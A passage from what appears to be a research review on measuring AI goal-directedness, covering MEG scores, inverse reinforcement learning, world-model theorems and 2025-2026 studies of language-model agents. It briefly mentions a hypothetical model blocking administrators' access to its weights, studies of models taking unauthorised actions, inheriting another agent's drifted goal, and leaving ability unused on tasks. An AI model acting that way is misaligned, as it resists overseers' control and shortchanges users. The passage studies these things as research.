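| A mouse that learns the same but chooses that side only 60% of the time | Yes | 0.02 |
| A clockwork toy that always turns right | No | 0.69 |
| A frozen policy that sees the cheese and always heads for it | No | 0.69 |
| A rock that happens to be the best of ten possible sizes for blocking a pipe | No | 2.30 |

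In the second row, MEG gives more information, because a plain yes doesn't show how weakly the mouse's behaviour follows its goal. In the third and fifth rows, the causal test gives the better answer, because MEG can't distinguish accidental from deliberate success in a single setting, a weakness Kenton and colleagues also found in the Bayesian method. In the fourth row, the better answer depends on what one wants to predict. The frozen policy should be treated as goal-directed when predicting where the robot will go on ordinary ice, but not when predicting what it will do on different ice.

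According to MacDermott and colleagues, one advantage of MEG is that it doesn't require anyone to label some variables as mechanisms. They point out that their seeing mouse and the mouse on ice have essentially the same causal structure. The causal algorithm finds an agent if the modeller calls the cheese's location a mechanism, but not if the modeller treats it as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. MEG gives the same result either way. With MEG, the observer also adds a utility to the graph as a hypothesis about the system, whereas the causal algorithm has to find the utility among the existing variables.

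"Measuring Goal-Directedness" acknowledges that MEG's main drawback is that its results may not hold when conditions change, and suggests measuring it across interventions as future work. The clockwork toy shows how this could help. Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the right in half the trials and mostly on the left in the other half, and announces the likelier side in advance. The toy turns right every time, so over all the trials it gets the cheese half the time and scores zero. A mouse that responds to the announcement scores 0.69. The experimenter has to pool the trials before calculating the score, because the toy would score 0.69 in each half separately, in one for choosing the better side and in the other for choosing the worse.

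## Can behaviour settle which goal a system has?

A high MEG score shows that a goal predicts a system's behaviour well, but another goal may predict it equally well. This problem is familiar in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to work out a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the complete set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A policy π is optimal for rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

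(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward in each state, P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps with each step of delay. In words, switching to another action for one step would never increase long-run reward.

Suppose a mouse decides at every step whether to be in the left-hand or the right-hand square next, and it always chooses the right-hand one. The condition then requires only that the reward on the right be at least as high as the reward on the left. Rewards of 0 on the left and 1 on the right fit, and so do −3 and 7. Rewards of 0 in both squares also fit, because going right is then no worse than going left.

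Every policy is optimal under the zero reward function in every environment, so no experiment can exclude it. But it is easy to dismiss as an explanation, because it gives every policy the same reward and therefore predicts only random actions, which makes MEG zero.

### Experiments that narrow the field

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change the system's choices in any environment. The ambiguity matters when two reward functions lead to the same choices in the environment the observer saw but to different choices in another.

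In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Only x may be rewarding, or square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths, may also have a smaller reward. Moving the walls can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the agent heads for y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11 steps away. If each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 20%, and nothing else in the maze is rewarding, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x.

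An experimenter who can arrange the environment in any way at all can recover the whole reward function:

1. Let the agent choose between pairs of states, and keep the preferred state from each pair until only the best one is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. Give the worst state a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. The probability at which the agent switches is that state's reward. Each choice halves the range in which the reward can lie.

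The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. With 100 states, it takes 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst, and 10 more to measure all the other rewards to within about 0.001.

Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid where the highest reward was 10. The best single-maze method still misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5 on average, so they recommend using several mazes.

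The guarantee also requires the agent to behave optimally in every environment. Arghal and colleagues consider such assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

### Goals and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is rational. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns reward functions into policies and contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy. With a suitable planner, any reward function can produce any policy.

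The table gives four descriptions of a mouse that always heads for the cheese.

| Description | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese lover | Picks the best action | 1 for getting the cheese |
| Confused cheese hater | Picks the worst action | −1 for getting the cheese |
| Indifferent mouse | Heads for the cheese whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |
| Step lover | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step towards the cheese |

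Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest description doesn't solve the problem. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function always gives back the policy, so no description can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Describing the indifferent mouse or the step lover takes only that program and a few extra lines, so both descriptions are close to the minimum length. The confused cheese hater differs from the cheese lover by two minus signs, so simplicity can't separate those two either.

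The sensible description of a mouse is short, as the degenerate ones are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for people the sensible description is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and a full description would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim about length is a conjecture, but if it is right, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate descriptions over the sensible one. If each extra bit of program length halves a description's weight, a description that is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible description is the shortest.

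Experiments like Amin and Singh's can't distinguish the cheese lover from the confused cheese hater, because the two behave identically in every maze. For the same reason, an observer who only wants to predict the mouse can use either description. The difference matters to someone who wants to help the mouse, because they would bring cheese to the cheese lover and take it away from the cheese hater. Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with this second use, in which an AI system infers what people want and acts on it.

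They conclude that attributing a goal requires normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these can't come from observation. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. MEG includes one, that a system with a goal will follow a soft-optimal policy with a single rationality parameter. Requiring this parameter to be positive would rule out the confused cheese hater by definition, without revealing anything about the mouse. In Dennett's intentional stance the assumption is explicit, since one begins by treating the system as rational.

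### What a capable agent must know

Other researchers take the goal as given and ask what behaviour reveals about an agent's knowledge of its environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a theorem about agents that keep their regret low when the environment changes. They did this by finding the exact mixture of changes at which the agent's choice switches.

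Suppose a mouse on a dry floor picks a side, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The observer doesn't know this probability. The observer announces that they will move the cheese to the left with probability m and otherwise keep it where it is, then gradually raises m. Going right succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − m), so an optimal mouse switches to the left when m passes 4/9. The observer can calculate from this switching point that the original probability was 0.5/(1 − 4/9) = 0.9. If the mouse's regret can be as high as 0.1, it might switch too early or too late, and the estimate could be between 0.82 and 1. If its regret is at most 0.01, the estimate is between 0.89 and 0.91.

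Richens and Everitt prove that in almost all environments, the choices of an optimal agent reveal the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences its utility. For an agent that is slightly worse than optimal, the errors grow in proportion to its regret, and some weak causal links may be missed. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent knows which change has occurred, and copes with every change that alters variables without reference to other variables, as well as every random mixture of such changes
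- the agent's decision doesn't influence its utility through other variables
- some change in the environment would change the best policy
- the observer knows the agent's utility function.

The mouse on ice doesn't meet the second condition, because its choice affects its utility through its position. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such cases.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that cope with new goals instead of new environments. The environment is finite and fully visible to the agent, its rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent acts without randomness and accepts goals as instructions, including sequences of up to n sub-goals. Its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's policy then determines the probability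 P of each transition between states, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof relies on either-or goals, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an explicit version. With its first move, the agent commits to either at most k successes in n attempts or more than k, and then it has to make the attempts. Suppose each attempt is a mouse's step on ice, which takes it to its chosen side with probability 0.75. Over 100 attempts, a perfect agent commits to "more than k" when k is 74 and to "at most k" when k is 75, and this switch reveals the probability.

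For the same ice, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Longest sequence of sub-goals | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.065 | 0.19 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.019 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode accurate knowledge of its environment if it can keep up that rate over very long tasks. But Richens and colleagues prove that one can't infer anything about the environment's transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on the next step.

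The method was also tested on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This result is encouraging for practical use, although the environments were tiny.

Nayebi extends the result to agents that act partly at random and do well only on average. Suppose one bet succeeds with probability 0.75 and the opposite bet with probability 0.25. An agent whose success rate is within 10% of the best possible can choose the wrong bet at most 15% of the time, so its choices still indicate which bet is more likely to succeed. Nayebi also proves that agents that can't see the whole state need a memory resembling beliefs, but their behaviour may no longer reveal the environment's hidden rules. *General Agents Contain World Models,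 even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem in similar directions and to less general agents.

Even with a perfect agent, an observer cannot learn everything. The observer might learn exactly how often the mouse slips when it goes right and when it goes left, but these rates don't show whether a mouse that slipped going right would also have slipped if it had gone left.

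These theorems improve on interpreting a system as having beliefs, because one can check the recovered probabilities against the real environment. But they don't identify a goal. Richens and colleagues describe a symmetry among the environment, the goal and the policy. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from an environment and a policy, and their own method derives the environment from a goal and a policy. They add that the theorem shows that a policy encodes a model of the environment, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

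### Knowing the goal but not the next move

Even an observer who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer from behaviour in a single setting. They assume that the system chooses whatever is best according to its model of the world, and that this model is correct about the effects of its decisions in its training setting.

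Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to achieve as many good outcomes as possible. Outcomes also depend on blood pressure. The observer has seen the results of both treatments, given here for every five patients:

| Blood pressure | Patients | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Poor | 3 | 1 | 1 |

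The hospital then starts giving every patient a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. B did better than A in patients with good blood pressure and no worse in the others, which seems to favour B. But nobody has seen how the three patients with poor blood pressure would respond to A or B after taking the new drug, so the AI's model could predict a good outcome for all three or for none.

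- Under A, between one and four of the five patients could have good outcomes.
- Under B, between two and five could.

The advantage of B over A, as the AI sees it, can therefore be anything from 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.4 to 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree with all the observations but favour different treatments, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when the change fixes some variables. To rule out A in a case like this one, B's worst possible result must be better than A's best. Suppose that four patients in five had good blood pressure to begin with, and that all four did well with B but only two did with A. B would then work for at least four patients and A for at most three, so the observer could be certain the AI would choose B. Prediction is easier when the new setting resembles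 situations that were common in the old one.

Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour alone can't reveal whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful. These limits don't contradict the world-model theorems, which assume an observer who sees how an agent responds to a wide range of changes or goals. A safety test that covers only one setting is closer to the medical example. Even a high MEG score for the right goal on such a test would leave it partly uncertain how the system behaves in other settings.

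### In the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue from several examples, most of them variations on the mouse that looks for cheese, and some are more convincing than others.

In one variation, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive. In another variation, the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it moves, and random behaviour again looks optimal.

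MEG gives zero for both the missing cheese and the black hole, because the mouse can't influence the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the zero for the missing cheese, but object that it is also the highest score available, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of zero means that none of them is evidence of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also say that the result for the black hole depends on how one models it. A modeller could give different utilities to falling in from the left and from the right, but that would be a different goal.

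The score can also miss a goal that the mouse does have. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid because it expects to find cheese scores zero for getting cheese, since MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score from what the mouse can actually bring about, not from what it believes. An experimenter could address this by including trials that do contain cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard's next example puts two mice in the grid. The mice decide at the same time, and each observes the other's decision. Rajcic and Søgaard draw this as a causal graph with a loop, and argue that such loops make the calculation intractable. But if the decisions are simultaneous, each mouse can only respond to what it expects the other to do. The loop is then between the mice's decision rules rather than their choices, as in Hammond and colleagues' graphs. If the mice instead react to each other's moves,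 a graph with a separate variable for each moment has no loop.

Calculating one mouse's MEG doesn't require solving the whole game. Suppose there is a piece of cheese on each side, mice that choose the same side share it, and the second mouse goes right 70% of the time. The first mouse can expect 0.85 of a piece if it goes left and 0.65 if it goes right, so if it always goes left, its MEG is 0.69. That score might change if the second mouse went right more or less often. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the computation needed to work out how several agents would best respond to each other grows quickly with the number of decisions.

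They also tested whether a system's goal can be identified from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither type did better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, because the same goal can be realised in many different ways, though they acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations could be responsible.

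The experiment provides little evidence about whether networks encode goals. In a network with ten hidden units, reordering the units gives about 3.6 million arrangements of the weights that all compute the same thing, so a given weight has no fixed role for a classifier to learn. The weights must contain information about the task, because they determine how the network responds to examples of it. Activations, the values a network computes as it processes an input, are more promising to study. Arghal and colleagues decoded a goal's approximate location from the activations of a language model.

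Rajcic and Søgaard have a better argument for doubting that a goal lies wholly inside a system. A mouse may have learned to look for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow, and an astronaut may be heading for Venus while thinking of it as the Evening Star. Their goals depend partly on the world outside them. This is a good reason not to rely on internal states alone, but it is less of a problem for MEG, which an observer can calculate for outcomes in the world. An experimenter can offer the mouse white cheese and yellow wax to see which it follows. Because the Evening Star is Venus, no experiment can separate the astronaut's two possible goals, but both descriptions predict the same journey.

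The objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese now or only to secure it for later. If the cheese in an experiment is always yellow, fresh and nearby, the goals of getting cheese, getting yellow cheese and getting fresh cheese all receive the same score. Varying the colour and freshness would separate these goals, but one can always add another detail to a goal's description.

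Amin and Singh's method works well when the list of features is fixed. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states but adds only about two experiments, although each experiment then has to cover twice as many states. However, the method can't supply the list, and a feature that nobody thought of may matter in a new setting. Rajcic and Søgaard's example from AI safety is a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its weights. Tests on one server might not show whether the model would do this everywhere or only when someone was about to replace it. An observer can establish a goal only at the level of detail used to describe the outcomes.

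Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score reveals no underlying property of the system. The score does depend on the observer's model, but observers who agree on that model can check the score, just as they can check Orseau and colleagues' odds.

Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that such measures can be useful. They ask researchers to state the assumptions behind the measures prominently and to use the measures only in suitable settings. They propose putting AI systems into realistic simulations with other agents and watching how goal-directed behaviour develops, without first defining the goals. They accept that people may later use AI systems in ways that no simulation anticipated. Bellot and colleagues' medical example shows how serious this limitation can be, since behaviour in a simulation could be consistent with opposite choices outside it.

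## What do tests of goal-directedness find in language models?

A language model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or doesn't use it, and a success rate alone doesn't show which. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests models on 77 long command-line tasks. The strongest of 15 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 48.1% of them. On one of the four kinds of task in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate fell from 96% on the shortest tasks to 4% on the longest. These figures don't show that models pursue their goals less firmly on longer tasks. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 and can't undo its mistakes will complete about 90% of 10-step tasks but only 5% of 300-step tasks, even if it uses its full ability at every step.

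### Adjusting for ability

Suppose two mice each head for the side with the cheese 80% of the time. One has perfect sight but sometimes wanders off. The other has poor sight, identifies the correct side only 80% of the time, and always goes where it thinks the cheese is. Both mice get the same MEG score if the observer calculates it from the cheese's true location.

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

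GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its ability allows − random performance).

The sharp-sighted mouse could succeed every time, and random choice would succeed half the time, so it scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The short-sighted mouse scores 0.3/0.3 = 1, because it does as well as it can. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the system's ability. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest this kind of adjustment could deal with odd cases such as a stone that supposedly craves cheese, but the formula gives the stone 0/0, which is undefined, because its best performance is no better than its random performance.

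Everitt and colleagues estimate a language model's ability by splitting each task into parts and testing the model on each part alone. Their tasks involve three to five toy blocks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing the arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
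| Plan and execute | The same, but also build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | The same, but measure the blocks first | All five |

When a model has to build two towers, the simulation replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes adds an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a standard error of 10%. A model can measure each block any number of times. With one measurement per block, it would put blocks of 8 and 9 centimetres in the wrong order about 20% of the time. With ten per block, it would do so less than 1% of the time.

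For the information-gathering task, the researchers work out the best performance a model's ability allows as follows:

1. Ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, many times over, and record its errors.
2. Take the true heights of the blocks in the main task and add errors drawn at random from that record.
3. Stack the two blocks that now look tallest, and note the true height of the tower.
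4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

### Unused ability

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even they seemed to score slightly below 1 on information gathering and the combined task, though the gap was within the margin of error. Most of the other models left some of their ability unused. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

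Goal-directedness scores differ from task performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they had to both plan and build, so they received lower goal-directedness scores.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and then built its towers without doing so. In another run, though, it measured four blocks once, remeasured only the two that looked tallest, and built the best possible tower. Everitt and colleagues accept that measuring less would be justified if the towers were still the best available, but for most models they weren't.

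The gap might also arise because models do worse in long conversations. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length doesn't fully explain the gap.

Encouragement had a moderate effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when its instructions included "really go for it" and worse ones when they included "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The difference was largest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far worse than its measured ability would allow.

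The method's weak point is its test of ability, because a model can use less than its full ability there too. A model that always took a single measurement would estimate heights poorly on both the ability test and the main task, and would get a goal-directedness score of 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. But they also use the number of measurements on the short task as a second measure of goal-directedness, and it ranks the models similarly. If the less goal-directed models also stopped early on the ability test, their ability was underestimated and their scores are too high.

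A low score could also mean that the model can't work out how to combine the parts. The researchers read the transcripts and found that models nearly always had the right approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A score clearly below 1 is therefore fairly good evidence of unused ability, while a score of 1 shows only that a model does as well on the whole task as its performance on the parts predicts.

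Newer models have since replaced all eight, and nobody appears to have repeated the block tasks on their successors. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do, but these often made up the environment's replies, so they were difficult to test systematically.

### One model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues studied a single model in more depth. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model with public weights, to reach a goal square on a grid in as few moves as possible. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side, with six densities of walls from an open floor to a maze. There were 10 grids for each combination of size and density and 10 runs on each grid, or 3,000 runs in all. A run ended when the model reached the goal or had used 1.5 times the minimum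 number of moves.

The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 67% in mazes. The researchers set the model to reason only briefly because with more reasoning it often failed to finish on large, dense grids. This setting may have caused some of its errors.

The researchers then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping rows with columns, or swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference across 300 pairs of grids. This is reasonable evidence that the model was responding to the goal and the walls rather than following a habit, such as preferring to move right.

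When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, however, and without a matching grid that had no key for comparison, it is hard to know how many of those moves would have gone in that direction anyway.

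A second test did include matching grids. Two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Choosing that path added no steps, so the preference is a bias but not a failure to pursue the goal. The success rate was 71% with the key and 76% without it, and with about 100 pairs of runs, a difference that small could be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in video games. A simpler explanation is that the model was responding to their instructions, which stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. The model received these instructions even when there was no door.

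### Looking for the goal inside the model

An agent that tries its best to reach a goal can still make wrong moves if it misjudges where the goal is. To find out what GPT-OSS-20B represented about each grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict something about a situation from a model's activations. They used activations from just before and just after the model's written reasoning.

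| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What each square contains | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Wrong by 3.2 steps on average | Wrong by 2.7 steps on average |
| The next move | 42% correct | 66% correct |

The decoded maps were blurred. Before the model reasoned, the probe recognised the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the grid, and the model's own position in 72% to 100%, but it also labelled neighbouring squares the same way. Its best guess at either position was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids, but it did worse on walls.

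Reasoning seems to make information about the layout less prominent in the activations and information about the next move more prominent. The same pattern appeared when the probe predicted several moves at once. Activations from after reasoning gave better predictions for up to four moves, but those from before reasoning were better for longer sequences. The probe predicted the first five moves correctly from the pre-reasoning activations in 7.3% of runs. Guessing each move at random would succeed in 0.1%, but this is a weak baseline because paths through a grid often continue in a straight line.

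These probes were small neural networks. A linear probe identified only 39% of squares on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 76% for the network, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly. The comparison doesn't support this, because the linear probe receives the activations and a square's coordinates and adds up a contribution from each. Changing the activations therefore shifts its score for a given label by the same amount on every square. It can't learn that the goal is in one corner of one grid and in the opposite corner of another, however simply the model encodes the goal's position.

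The researchers also compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Two of the four directions are often equally good on an open floor, so some wrong moves would be right on the decoded map by chance, and the researchers don't estimate how many. Across all moves, about 87% were right on the real grid, compared with about 83% on the decoded map. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the fit with the decoded map, but it also made more moves count as correct.

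A successful probe shows that activations contain information, but the model may not use it. To test for use, Arghal and colleagues ran the model on two grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying activations at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers changed it only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Copying at those positions is close to replacing the question or the answer, so it reveals little about what happens in between.

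*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports stronger causal evidence in two larger models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. A linear probe predicted which of two tasks each model would choose, and adding the probe's direction to the model's activations strongly affected the choice. These results concern a preference between tasks, not the location of a goal or a plan for reaching it.

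Xu and Rivera had earlier used activations to classify whole models. They trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with feedback on either every piece of text or a single piece chosen at random. They assumed that sparse feedback resembles a reward for reaching a distant goal. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds of model apart, and still did so when the researchers trained the models on a different set of problems. It placed models with feedback on ten pieces of text between the two. The classifier detected how a model had been trained, but the experiment doesn't show whether the sparsely trained models behaved in a more goal-directed way. Xu and Rivera call the corresponding tests in a simple taxi game inconclusive.

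### Stronger models and longer tasks

Several studies from 2026 test whether newer models keep pursuing a goal over a long task. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a set number of items in a collection of software files. Each item was fairly easy to find, so failure is less likely to be due to a lack of ability. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI, running GPT-5.4, completed many tasks that required 50 items, but only three out of nine in each condition when the tasks required 100.

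In a simpler set-up, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 17% or 31% of tasks, depending on the software around it. Preventing the model from stopping early was not enough for it to reach large targets reliably. When the software kept a record of which items the model had submitted and which pages it had searched, success rose to 69% and 78%. This suggests that much of the problem was losing track of progress rather than giving up on the goal.

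In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models running a simulated investment fund to maximise profit, while messages from other parties urged them to cut emissions instead. Arike, Donoway and colleagues had developed the simulation in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, where they found that earlier models drifted from their goal. The newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations.

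That changed when the models took over from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that had already drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal, though GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions stated that the whole budget counted, including shares the fund already held. Lack of ability can't easily explain these failures, since the same models had managed the fund well when they started fresh.

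Persistence can also be excessive. Participants could change goals in one task from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. A test that rewards persistence, such as repeatedly rebuilding a tower that keeps falling down, could count excessive persistence as goal-directedness.

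Other results suggest that pursuit of a goal explains only part of what models do. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of situations in which 23 models might take unauthorised actions. The six strategic features explained the models' behaviour about as well as the six non-strategic ones, and the balance didn't change as models became more capable. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that models' errors become less consistent as their reasoning gets longer, which one would not expect from a system that steadily pursues the wrong goal.

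Arghal and colleagues' findings about a goal's internal representation rest on one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, in one kind of puzzle, and none of these studies repeats their work on its maps and plans. They also tried a stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, on a harder version of the maze that hid squares until the agent came near them. They dropped this version because GPT-5.1-Thinking, like the smaller model, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends.

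### What each score is relative to

Each study fixes a frame before it measures anything.

| Study | Who sets the goal | Which variables count | What counts as optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | The prompt | Heights of the towers | The best result that the model's scores on the parts predict |
| Arghal and colleagues, behaviour | The prompt | Positions of the agent, goal and walls | A shortest path on the real grid |
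| Arghal and colleagues, decoded maps | The prompt | The same positions, as decoded from activations | A shortest path on the decoded map |
| Xu and Rivera, language models | Nobody | Activations | Nothing; the score is resemblance to sparsely trained models |
| Cai and colleagues | The prompt | Number of different valid items | Reaching the requested number within the allowed steps |
| Menon and colleagues | The prompt | Money in each kind of share | The whole budget in shares that serve the goal |

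Applying a result to another frame requires new measurements. Everitt and colleagues' score requires a task that splits into parts, with a separate test for each. The stable ranking of models suggests that the score might generalise, but all their tasks used blocks, and they would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. Extending the maze results to another model would require its weights, new probes, and an environment in which researchers can calculate the best move. If the agent can't see the whole grid, the shortest path is no longer a fair standard, because finding it would take luck. Before applying Xu and Rivera's classifier to another frame, researchers would need evidence that its scores predict the pursuit of some goal.

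The result may also change if someone other than the user sets the goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short, which would conflict with measuring blocks carefully. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in 20 models, which chose the shorter of two versions of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. This difference was larger in more capable models. A model that stops measuring early may therefore score low if the goal is to build a good tower but high if the goal is to finish quickly.

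Researchers also have to choose where to draw the line between ability and goal-directedness. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes agents that came across a ready-made solution to their task and didn't use it, although a separate test showed that they could have. They weren't suspicious of it, and on software repair tasks more than 96% of these attempts never mentioned it. Researchers could describe this as a failure to use an ability or as a lack of the ability to notice what is relevant. GPT-5.4's trouble with keeping count can also be classified in either way. The model falls short in goal-directedness if researchers treat keeping count as part of pursuing the goal, but the same behaviour could earn a score of 1 if they test keeping count separately and include it among the model's abilities.

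## Do the formal results support relational accounts of agency?

Before researchers can score a language model's goal-directedness, they have to decide whose goal matters and what counts as ability. Since the 1980s, sociologists and philosophers of technology have argued that decisions like these help make something an agent. On their relational account, agency arises from relations among people, things and practices, and no single entity has it. The formal results seem to support this account because so many verdicts change with the frame, but the account combines several claims, and the results bear on each differently.

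### The relational view

The French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour laid the basis of actor-network theory, which explains events by tracing the links among people and things. Callon's *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986) applied this approach to a dispute about why scallops were declining in St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany. Callon set three rules: stay impartial between the parties, explain their conflicting views in the same terms, and drop every prior distinction between the natural and the social. Under these rules, a researcher can't start by assuming that only the scientists and fishermen act, and not the scallops.

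One of Latour's examples is a speed bump. Drivers who would ignore a warning sign slow down to protect their suspension, so the planners, the bump and the drivers together produce the slower traffic.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked for years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, brought these ideas to computing. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, she describes Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia. During an operation, control of vital functions such as breathing passes step by step from the patient to an arrangement of staff, machines and routines, and then back afterwards. In her book *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), Suchman turns from the status of human-like machines to how people come to treat humans and machines as alike or different, and with what consequences.

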